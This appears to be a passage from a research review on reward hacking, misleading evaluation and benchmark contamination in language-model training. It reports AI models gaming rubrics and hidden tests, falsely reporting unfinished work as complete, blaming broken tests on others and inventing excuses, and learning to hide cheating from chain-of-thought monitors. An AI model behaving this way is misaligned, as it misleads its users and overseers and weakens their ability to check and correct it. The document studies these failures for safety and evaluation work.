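*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divergence and tried to reduce it. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the maximum length.

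Even if the stronger judge is harsher, a constant difference in strictness would not make one score fall while the other rose. The stronger judge's errors could in principle change as the model's style changes. Yang and colleagues mention this possibility and cite the empty templates as evidence against it.

To address this, they leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. A template that satisfies "is well organised" earns nothing for doing so when that criterion is left out. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to a prompt, so comparisons stay fair. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

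| Questions and reward | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria left out | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria left out | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The science model still lost 16.4 points after its peak. Stopping at the peak would have preserved more quality than dropping criteria and continuing to train, but a developer needs the expensive judge to find the peak. The training reward doesn't show it, because it averaged over 92% late in training in every run, with or without the method.

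Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and in the experiments it further improved the stronger judge's scores. Neither version can add a penalty for padding to a rubric that lacks one. The study also couldn't detect this kind of omission, because both judges used the same rubrics.

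*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for more controlled tests, in which the training judge has known biases. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training can produce outputs that mislead even the strong judge used as the gold standard.

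### Meta's rubrics from expert writing

Researchers at Meta tried to fix the rubric before training on it. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that when Meta announced the work in September 2026, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed they had "solved the AI slop problem". *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October paper by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), gives the full account.

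The researchers first tested existing judges. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked which version was better, the judges chose the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 helped create, the machine-written section scored higher every time.

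These rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so they rewarded an introduction that summarised the whole paper and penalised an expert who left details for later. A model trained on such a rubric would learn to include too much, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model did.

Li and colleagues assume that the published section is better than its replacement. This is plausible for carefully chosen papers, but they don't report having outside readers compare the two. Some of the judges' choices may have been right, since experts in Miletić and Falk's study found machine-polished passages easier to understand.

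To make better rubrics, the researchers refined the instructions that a model follows when it writes a rubric for a given section. They used 52 sections from 13 papers, with eight papers for development and five for validation. In each round, a second model received the cases where the current rubrics had scored a machine version above the expert's, and it revised the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour. The researchers told this second model to use differences in quality and ignore superficial signs of machine writing. A length limit stopped it from simply adding criteria.

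On the validation papers, the expert's text at first scored an average of 4.2 points below the machine text. By the fifth revision it scored 2.76 points above, its largest lead, mostly because the machine text's scores fell. The final rubrics rewarded sections that served their specific purpose, selected details carefully and used few words.

A process like this could produce rubrics that reward human style instead of good writing. Li and colleagues checked for this by grouping human papers by quality. Under the learned rubrics, human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for poor ones. Rubrics that rewarded only human style would probably have given similar leads in all three groups.

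The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round, they made a second set of rubrics aimed at the faults the model still had, trained on both sets, and kept a third set for checking. The table gives GPT-5.6's grades on a scale where the experts' sections score 10.

| Writer | Rubrics 1 | Rubrics 2 | Rubrics 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
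| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after training on rubrics 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after training on rubrics 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After the first round, an evaluator with only the first rubrics would have concluded that Qwen wrote better than the experts. But scores on the third rubrics did not improve, and scores on the second fell sharply, partly because the researchers had made the second rubrics to expose this model's faults.

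The second round did raise scores on rubrics kept out of training, from 8.4 to 9.6. This is the best evidence in the study that the method improves writing. Li and colleagues rank models by their lowest score on any of the three sets of rubrics, which puts Qwen ahead of Opus 5.5, 9.6 to 9.4. On the third set alone, the two models tie.

When models had to continue a published work of fiction, Qwen's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, and the best of the other models scored 6.8. In this test, the researchers used the same kind of rubrics as in training and changed only the judge, so the gain may be partly specific to those rubrics. For sections of Wikipedia articles, Qwen's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the training judge was too weak. When they used Qwen3.5-27B itself as a judge, it scored machine-written stories and articles above human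 ones even with the learned rubrics.

In the stories, simple counts showed a side effect that the rubric scores did not reflect. The last column shows a version of the model that the researchers also rewarded for matching human writing on similar counts.

| Story continuations | Human | Before training | Trained on rubrics | Trained on rubrics and counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
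| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubrics doubled the average sentence length, to almost 60% above the human authors' average. Adding the counts to the reward corrected most of this but left the rubric score at 8.2, so more natural sentences apparently didn't raise the judge's score. A simple count can therefore be a useful check on a sophisticated judge, as long as it isn't part of the reward.

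### The weight of 38 human judgments

People compared the trained Qwen model's writing with the untrained model's only 38 times. In 18 of these comparisons, Li and colleagues judged sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred the trained model 16 times. In the other 20, they judged story continuations and preferred the trained model 19 times.

The result is unlikely to be luck, since someone choosing at random would have less than a one in a thousand chance of picking the favored model at least 16 times out of 18. The size of the advantage is less certain, because 16 out of 18 is compatible with a true preference rate from about 65% to 99%.

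The choice of judges is a bigger limitation. The judges wrote the papers, so they knew what the introductions should say. But they had also designed the training and knew which faults it should remove. Even with the names hidden, they could have favoured the version with a narrower focus because they considered that good writing. Readers from outside the project might weigh missing details differently.

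All 38 comparisons were also against the untrained model. They support the claim that training improved Qwen's writing, at least as judged by the people who designed it. They don't test whether the trained model's sections are as good as an expert's or better than Opus 5.5's, and they include no Wikipedia articles. A few hundred blind comparisons between the trained model's sections and the published ones, judged by researchers in the same fields, would be a much stronger test of whether Meta has solved the problem.

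### Training on cases like the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on examples that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared this with broader training in experiments on older Claude models. One test measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on similar cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

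Broader training carried over to different situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on the test, where the model faces a dilemma itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

The test score alone couldn't have distinguished the two approaches, since both improved it. The study is about conduct, but researchers could test reasoning the same way by training one model on solutions with marked errors and another on explanations of why arguments fail, then comparing how well they reason in a subject neither training set covered.

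## Records from deployed models: field reports, surveys and training accidents

Researchers running an experiment know what they rewarded and can compare the model before and after training. Users of a released model see only its output, so they can report that its work looks better than it is, but they usually have to guess why.

### A field report on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

One detailed record of this kind is Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, published in April 2026. It describes his work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave them large research and programming tasks, and they often left part of the work undone while reporting success. Four of his cases:

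- He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one job to work on another. The model wrote new versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.
- A model built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but put the result of an intermediate step in the question. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem.
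- A model ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors, and the model reported that the task was done.
- A model merged several attempts at a task and described their differences without clearly flagging that one of them got its high score by cheating.

When Greenblatt asked directly whether anything was wrong, the models usually told him right away. Their original reports had left the problems out, so a reader checking for false sentences might have found none.

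The reports also contained a kind of filler that the earlier measures would miss. After stopping early, a model often listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks. Greenblatt learned little from the list, but it strongly implied that the work was complete. Such a list contains no stock phrases to count, and a model judge that rewards structure might give it a higher score.

### AI reviewers and misleading write-ups

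Greenblatt had separate copies of the model review the work. They assessed fairly simple cases reasonably well, especially when he told them not to trust existing descriptions. On harder cases, they sometimes accepted write-ups that claimed results the model doing the task hadn't achieved, occasionally even after he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. When that model launched its own reviewer, the instructions it wrote sometimes led to a much gentler review. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better.

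He then added a checklist that the model had to complete before stopping, and a program that let it stop only after it wrote a sentence confirming it had finished. Sometimes the model wrote the sentence when it hadn't finished. It also cited nonexistent time limits to excuse unfinished work.

Greenblatt noticed that a reviewer was somewhat worse at judging a project if the system running it had already used periodic reviews to decide what to do next. He presumes that the work had adapted to one kind of review and that this adaptation carried over to another. If he is right, a model judge can become less useful during a single project, even without any training on its scores. Fixes he tailored to his own tasks solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another, and he needed his own judgement to design them.

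### How well the report supports its explanation

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. In the online discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a reader argues that training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart. If it can't, both earn the same reward, and apparent success usually takes less work.

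In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on approval made wrong answers more convincing, but that doesn't show that the same thing happened to Opus 4.5. Greenblatt inferred the cause from the model's behaviour and acknowledges that he is guessing.

Other explanations fit some of the same cases. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it reached its context limit, so it may have learned that long runs were risky. In the asynchronous code case, training may have taught it not to change existing tests. Some failures may simply have been mistakes. To separate these causes, a developer could train two copies of a model, changing only how strictly graders check the hard tasks, then give both tasks like Greenblatt's.

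He also used the models in an unusual way, often running them for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of their abilities and outside ordinary software work. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task, but he doesn't know how widely that applies, and he expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with the model on typical tasks. The two models are hard to compare because his work changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out. The report is therefore good evidence that these behaviours occur but weak evidence of how common they are.

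Others in the discussion gave similar examples. One programmer wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed, without checking, that the test had already been failing. A reader pointed to an account by Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper. Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because it looked too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

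The head of a software security company described a purer case of filler. When the model found no real flaw in a customer's code, it tended to report something anyway, such as a warning that a page using Google Analytics would be at risk if someone compromised Google Analytics. That warning applies to any page using Google Analytics and gives the customer nothing to fix. These accounts make it less likely that the problems were specific to Greenblatt's set-up, although people with bad experiences had more reason to reply.

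### Replies from people at AI companies

One AI company employee, who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned", replied that the post had convinced them these behaviours were more common, and probably more important, than they had thought. But they attributed the behaviours to simple habits that had worked well in training, not to a deliberate plan to deceive. They pointed out that the models don't persistently hide their mistakes and generally admit them when asked.

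Greenblatt largely agreed and had himself attributed the behaviour to "subconscious" tendencies. He was less sure that anyone would know if a model covered up its mistakes at a very low rate.

If a model merely has a habit of leaving out bad news, an evaluator can look for omissions by asking "Did you complete all the instructions?" and comparing the answer with the original report. This check may fail if the model is trying to deceive, because it could give the same false account both times.

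In the same discussion, a commenter who had written Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) thought developers were making progress on the kind of fault Greenblatt described, but too slowly to keep up with the high-stakes work people were giving models. Another reader worried that even after developers fixed this fault, models would still try hard, fail at difficult problems and produce solutions that looked right even to the models themselves, so asking them whether anything was wrong wouldn't help.

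### Forecasts and later models

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear by then. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for the new models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree about what counts as good work.

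The condition about difficulty matters because a test with a fixed set of tasks can show steady improvement even if each new model oversells its hardest work as often as the last. If models oversell their work only on tasks they can barely manage, more capable models will do it less on the test because fewer of its tasks are hard for them.

The evidence on the next few models is mixed:

- **Claude Mythos Preview.** From Anthropic's published documents, Greenblatt guessed that this model was somewhat better but not hugely so. It still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a similar rate to earlier models. A commenter described a case from Anthropic's records in which the model had never started a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details. That case may have involved a version from before the model's release.
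- **Claude Opus 4.7.** Anthropic released it a few days after the post, and one commenter found it better at some of the listed behaviours, particularly doing only part of a task.
- **Claude Opus 4.8.** The announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, lists honesty among the most prominent improvements. A LessWrong review, *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card*, also reports that honesty improved quite a bit, but its author was summarising Anthropic's 244-page system card (the document that describes a model's tests), so this isn't independent confirmation.

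In the same system card, Anthropic acknowledges that its tests for laziness are short and artificial, and that they predict little about long tasks, where laziness is most likely. It also thinks newer models are increasingly likely to notice a problem and not mention it, which is close to what Greenblatt saw. Test results may therefore have improved without much change in what he described. None of this evidence covers more recent models, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

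### The workslop survey

Unlike Greenblatt, most people at work are not watching for faults. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, published a survey of 1,150 American desk workers in *Harvard Business Review*. They asked about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The survey described workslop to respondents without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025).

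About 40% of the workers surveyed said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, in the past month. By their own estimates, each case took up 1 hour and 56 minutes of their time on average, and about half thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per recipient, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 workers.

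Those two costs are consistent only if the $186 applies to people who received workslop. For all 10,000 workers, $186 a month would come to $22.3 million a year. If it applies to 41% of them, the share given in The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*, the total is $9.15 million a year. But BetterUp describes the $186 as a cost "per employee".

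The loss may be even smaller. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives the average time per instance as 1 hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work. If so, more than 80% of that time is work that moved from one colleague to another. This is unfair to the recipient, but the organisation loses only the extra 20 minutes. On that basis, the annual cost would be about $1.6 million instead of $9 million.

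Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out two gaps in the survey. It didn't ask what respondents would have received without AI. A colleague who sends a careless AI-written memo might otherwise have written a careless one themselves, which could have taken just as long to fix. The survey also asked only about bad AI work, so it can't show whether AI saved more time than it wasted. Collins concludes that the survey didn't measure lost productivity at all.

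The question was about work "that you believe is AI-generated", so respondents had to guess where it came from. Someone who thinks of AI writing as padded may blame AI for any padded memo and may not notice AI's part in a good one. The question also combined several faults, including being unhelpful, too long, hard to read or "fancy", so a yes could mean filler, an error or an unfamiliar style.

People's reports about their own conduct depended heavily on the question. Axios reports that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. BetterUp reports that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the work they sent might be workslop. The second question seems to have been easier to say yes to because it asked only about what might be true.

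BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. Its article recommends clearer guidance and better collaboration, then promotes the company's own employee development platform. It also reports 1,004 respondents in the text but 1,150 in a graphic. These problems don't show that the answers were false, and Stanford researchers took part. But an employer deciding whether to buy coaching would need better evidence, such as a trial that gave AI tools to randomly chosen teams and recorded how long their colleagues spent using and correcting the results.

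The survey does support a narrower conclusion. Many workers believe that colleagues send them polished, empty AI text, and they resent it.

### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, the voting site previously known as Chatbot Arena. The score put Meta second on the leaderboard, but it belonged to an experimental version that people could not download. Meta mentioned in the announcement's small print that this version was "optimized for conversationality". Users who compared the two versions found that the experimental one wrote longer, chattier answers with many emojis.

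LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. In an early analysis, it found that style and tone were an important factor. It also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

Both versions faced the same kind of vote on the same site, so the drop from 2nd to 32nd is good evidence that the differences between them won votes, but it doesn't show which differences mattered. Meta may have improved the content of some answers as well as their tone, and it didn't publish enough about the tuning for outsiders to separate the two effects.

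The votes weren't necessarily mistaken, since some people enjoy a chatty answer. But a developer choosing a model to summarise contracts would have learned little from them, and would have downloaded a different model from the one that received the score.

Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test sets. The leaderboard result didn't depend on leaked test items, because visitors write their own questions and there is no answer key. To score well, Meta only needed to know what kind of answer visitors tend to prefer.

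LMArena said Meta should have disclosed more clearly that its entry was customised for human preference, and changed its own policies to emphasise fair, reproducible evaluations. Such rules can ensure that the model scored is the one people receive, but they don't stop a company from tuning a model to win votes and then releasing it.

### Reasoning traces that reached the graders

Meta tuned its entry on purpose, but a developer can also tune a model to a measure by accident. Many researchers want developers to hide reasoning traces from the graders that set training rewards. If a model writes "I can't prove this step, so I'll assume it," a grader that sees the admission may lower the reward. The model may then learn to assume the step without saying so, and its trace would look sounder even though the reasoning hadn't improved.

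Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three such cases from Anthropic's disclosures. ("CoT" means chain of thought.) The table adds OpenAI's case, from Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

| Models | How graders saw the traces | Extent |
|---|---|---|
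| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether to avoid it | not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | technical error | under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | another technical error | about 8% of training episodes |
| Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | some graders had access by accident | 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking |

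A trajectory, or episode, is one attempt at a training task. Anthropic's 8% came from three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error went unnoticed through several models, although Redwood estimates that a few hours of checking should have caught it.

Outsiders couldn't have detected these accidents by reading traces. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently not exposing its traces to this kind of pressure, and cited how openly OpenAI's models wrote about their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later built a system to search its past training runs for the problem and found it had made the same mistake.

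### Why finding no measurable harm is weak reassurance

OpenAI investigated whether the accident had made its models' traces less informative and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood's review describes three kinds of evidence:

- Graders that saw the trace gave about the same rewards as graders that didn't.
- A score for how well a monitor can use the trace to detect what a model is doing stayed fairly constant during the affected training.
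- In experiments that graded traces deliberately, the properties that OpenAI examined didn't change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model.

This is good evidence against a large effect, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. A small effect on something rare would be much harder to find. Suppose a model admits to an unproved assumption in one trace out of 1,000. Someone who reads 1,000 traces has a 37% chance of seeing no such admission, and needs to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If training halved the rate, a researcher would need roughly 47,000 traces from before the change and as many from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

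Redwood's reviewer gives a more worrying example, in which a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader lowers the reward only in those. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so this extra disagreement would go unnoticed. The monitoring score would stay the same because the rest of the trace would be unchanged. Yet the model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while still having it.

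The affected share would be 1.5% of 0.1%, or 1.5 trajectories in 100,000. (The review mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000.) That could still be a lot of training, about 150 million tokens if the whole run covered ten trillion, which is the reviewer's rough guess. OpenAI keeps the true scale secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't calculate how much pressure the traces were under. The deliberate experiments help less here because they tested other properties, such as how confident a trace sounds, and training may change rare admissions at a different speed.

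The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused, and gave a roughly 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to hide signs of bad goals. These numbers are personal judgements, and they depend on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI shared an early draft with Redwood and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but it supported some claims with evidence it didn't publish. A reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable results would not find the case convincing.

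Even a clear decline in the traces would not prove that the accident caused it. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on uninformative traces. Rewarding a model's answers can also change how it writes its traces, even when the grader never sees them. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, but he attributes this mainly to other parts of training. Repeating the training without the exposure would help separate these causes. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitoring score, but it didn't rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

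## Keeping a measure out of training, and the case for using it there

A simple automatic check could probably have caught the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI that exposed reasoning traces to graders. Before a training run, the developer puts a random string into some practice traces and searches for it in everything the graders receive. If the string turns up, the run doesn't start. The search has to continue during the run, because engineers change the software and add new tasks. It will probably miss a trace that another program summarises before it reaches a grader, because the summary is unlikely to contain the string.

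This check only prevents accidents. When a developer uses a score as a reward on purpose, that score can no longer show whether training worked, so the developer needs another measure.

### Choosing a measure that makes different mistakes

Suppose the judge used in training and a second judge each miss 30% of padded answers. The second judge will catch 70% of the padded answers that got past the training judge if their mistakes are unrelated, but none if they miss the same answers.

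The easiest choice is a judge from another company's model family. But judges from different companies can still share a bias, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. And if the new judge uses the training rubric, it will miss whatever the rubric omits.

A measure that works differently from the training judge is less likely to share its mistakes. Li and colleagues, for example, counted words per sentence and found a side effect of training that did not show up in their rubric scores.

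### Private items and marker strings

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that developers may scrape a benchmark's questions from its own pages, pick them up from blog posts and teaching materials, or deliberately add them to training data to raise a score.

Evaluators can put the same long random string, often called a canary, in every test file. Developers can then remove any document that contains it, and outsiders can test for a leak by asking a model to complete the string. The string keeps test files out of training only if developers choose to filter, and blog posts that discuss a test question usually omit it.

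Keeping the test items private is safer. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard but a private test set, and publishes only examples that don't count towards the score. It also mentions encrypting test data and asking companies to guarantee that they won't train on it.

The disadvantage of a private test is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes. In Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents, a faulty build left one task's checking program with no correct result to compare against, so it accepted bad outputs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the average pass rate on this task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. In the same update, the rate on another task rose from 5% to 80%. Evaluators who repair a test therefore have to rerun older models on it, or they may mistake the effect of the repair for a change in the models' ability.

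A private test can also leak while a model is taking it. Evaluators usually have to send the questions to a company's servers to test its model. An agent may also search for the answers. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

New items can show how much an old test has leaked. GSM8K is a public set of grade-school mathematics problems from 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on it with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style without help from a language model.

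The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then ran three checks:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models older than GSM8K, which could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

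Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

That could mean their developers had filtered the data better, or that the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Even the models with large drops could reason. Phi-2 lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

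Scale Labs at first released only 50 of the GSM1k problems. It also kept a few in reserve that it never sent to any company. If a later model did much better on the problems companies had received than on the reserve, those problems had probably leaked through the companies' servers. Scale Labs promised to publish everything by June 2025, so GSM1k can no longer serve as a private test.

### Leaks in 2026

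*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that GSM8K and other old tests had leaked much further. The researchers gave four base models (pretrained only) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched.

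The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | GSM8K leaked | HumanEval (coding) leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

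ERNIE falls from first place to last. This is strong evidence that its scores are contaminated, but the adjusted average isn't an estimate of its ability, because it could have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the adjusted score only counts correct answers on the 19.9% of problems that weren't classed as leaked. ERNIE solved about 87% of those, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. The strict matching rule may also have missed some leaks, so 87% could be too high. A new set of problems, like GSM1k, would give a better estimate.

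The researchers also tested two post-trained models on DeepSWE, which Shi (2026) describes as 113 original software tasks with no published solution for a model to retrieve. When another team changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have adapted to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Running models older than DeepSWE on both versions would help separate these explanations, as it did for GSM1k.

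Better evidence comes from what Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote while working on Terminal-Bench. On 9 of 63 tasks, it mentioned a possible rule from the hidden tests that wasn't in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A model can sometimes guess such a rule, but it is hard to explain as a guess what happened in an earlier audit that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites, where Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after the auditors had changed the task to contradict it.

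Generating new problems automatically is cheaper than hiring people to write them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for leaks by asking three leading models to guess answer options they couldn't see. The models guessed right much less often on newly generated problems than on older benchmarks. They still got some right, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

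### SlopBench's published "held-out" prompts

Roongta and colleagues published SlopBench's 38 "held-out" prompts and included them in every score. They say that the label has no effect and that the results come with no guarantee against contamination. They had also used 20 of the 112 tasks in the pilot study to choose which features to score, so they partly designed the measure around its own test items.

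They suggest withholding the 38 prompts next time, but those prompts are already public, so a new version would need new ones.

Making SlopBench's prompts secret would make it harder to memorise answers, but a developer could still train towards the score because the formula is simple and the scoring code is public. They could write other emails and essays, score them with the same code and train on the result. The model would then do well on prompts it had never seen.

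### Limiting how often a team sees the scores

Scores on private items also become less reliable when a team keeps using them to choose models. The methods from the theory of reused test sets, such as reporting only pass or fail, slow this down. A team with 600 private problems could also use 300 for everyday decisions and split the rest into three sets of 100, using one set for each release and then retiring it.

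Smaller sets give less precise results. If a model solves 70 of 100 problems, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 5 points if it solves 210 of 300. The team should also record who saw which score and when, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether a set was still unused.

### Testing a measure with planted faults

None of these precautions helps if the measure is poor. Before relying on a measure, evaluators can take answers that experts consider sound and concise, add known faults to copies of them, and count how many the measure catches. To test a measure of filler, they could add a compliment, a needless caveat or a closing summary. To test a measure of reasoning, they could change a rule, delete a necessary step or insert a false one. They also need to run the measure on the original answers to count false alarms.

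With these two rates, an evaluator can estimate how common a fault really is:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a measure flags 60% of padded answers and 5% of clean ones. If it flags 16% of a model's answers, the estimated share of padded answers is (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 20%.

Suppose the developer then trains on this measure, and the model pads just as often but in new ways, so that the measure catches only 20% of the padded answers. The measure will flag 8% of all answers (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8). An evaluator who still uses the old catch rate will estimate that padding has fallen from 20% to about 5%, when it hasn't changed. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the test after training, with faults that resemble the new model's writing.

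Planted faults should range from obvious to subtle, because a measure that detects three added paragraphs may miss one empty sentence. They are likely to be easier to spot than natural faults, so a low catch rate is a good reason to reject a measure, but a high one doesn't prove that the measure will work on real outputs.

### Whether to train on the measures at all

Some researchers think developers must keep at least one measure out of training permanently, because every measure misses some faults. After a developer trains a model on a measure, that measure finds fewer faults, either because the model has stopped making them or because it now makes them in ways the measure can't detect. The score looks the same in both cases. To tell which has happened, the developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training and isn't too similar to those that were.

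In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a coding model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning trace. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in the trace.

Many on this side want the trace to be the protected measure. Current models can't do much step-by-step reasoning without writing it down, so a complicated deception would probably show up in the trace. These advocates worry that developers will begin by training traces to remove minor faults, such as slop, and lose evidence of serious ones. They also think developers should have to show that a method is safe before using it.

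Researchers on the other side reply that all training uses proxies. Human ratings, model judges and example answers are imperfect, yet training on them has produced models that are helpful and honest in most situations. These researchers think the real decision is which proxies to train on. If developers refuse to use a good one, the model keeps faults that training could have removed.

They also argue that strong, varied proxies can make real improvement easier to learn than concealment. A model might hide a false step from a monitor that reads its trace, but a second monitor that checks the answer could still catch the error, and fooling both may be harder than reasoning correctly.

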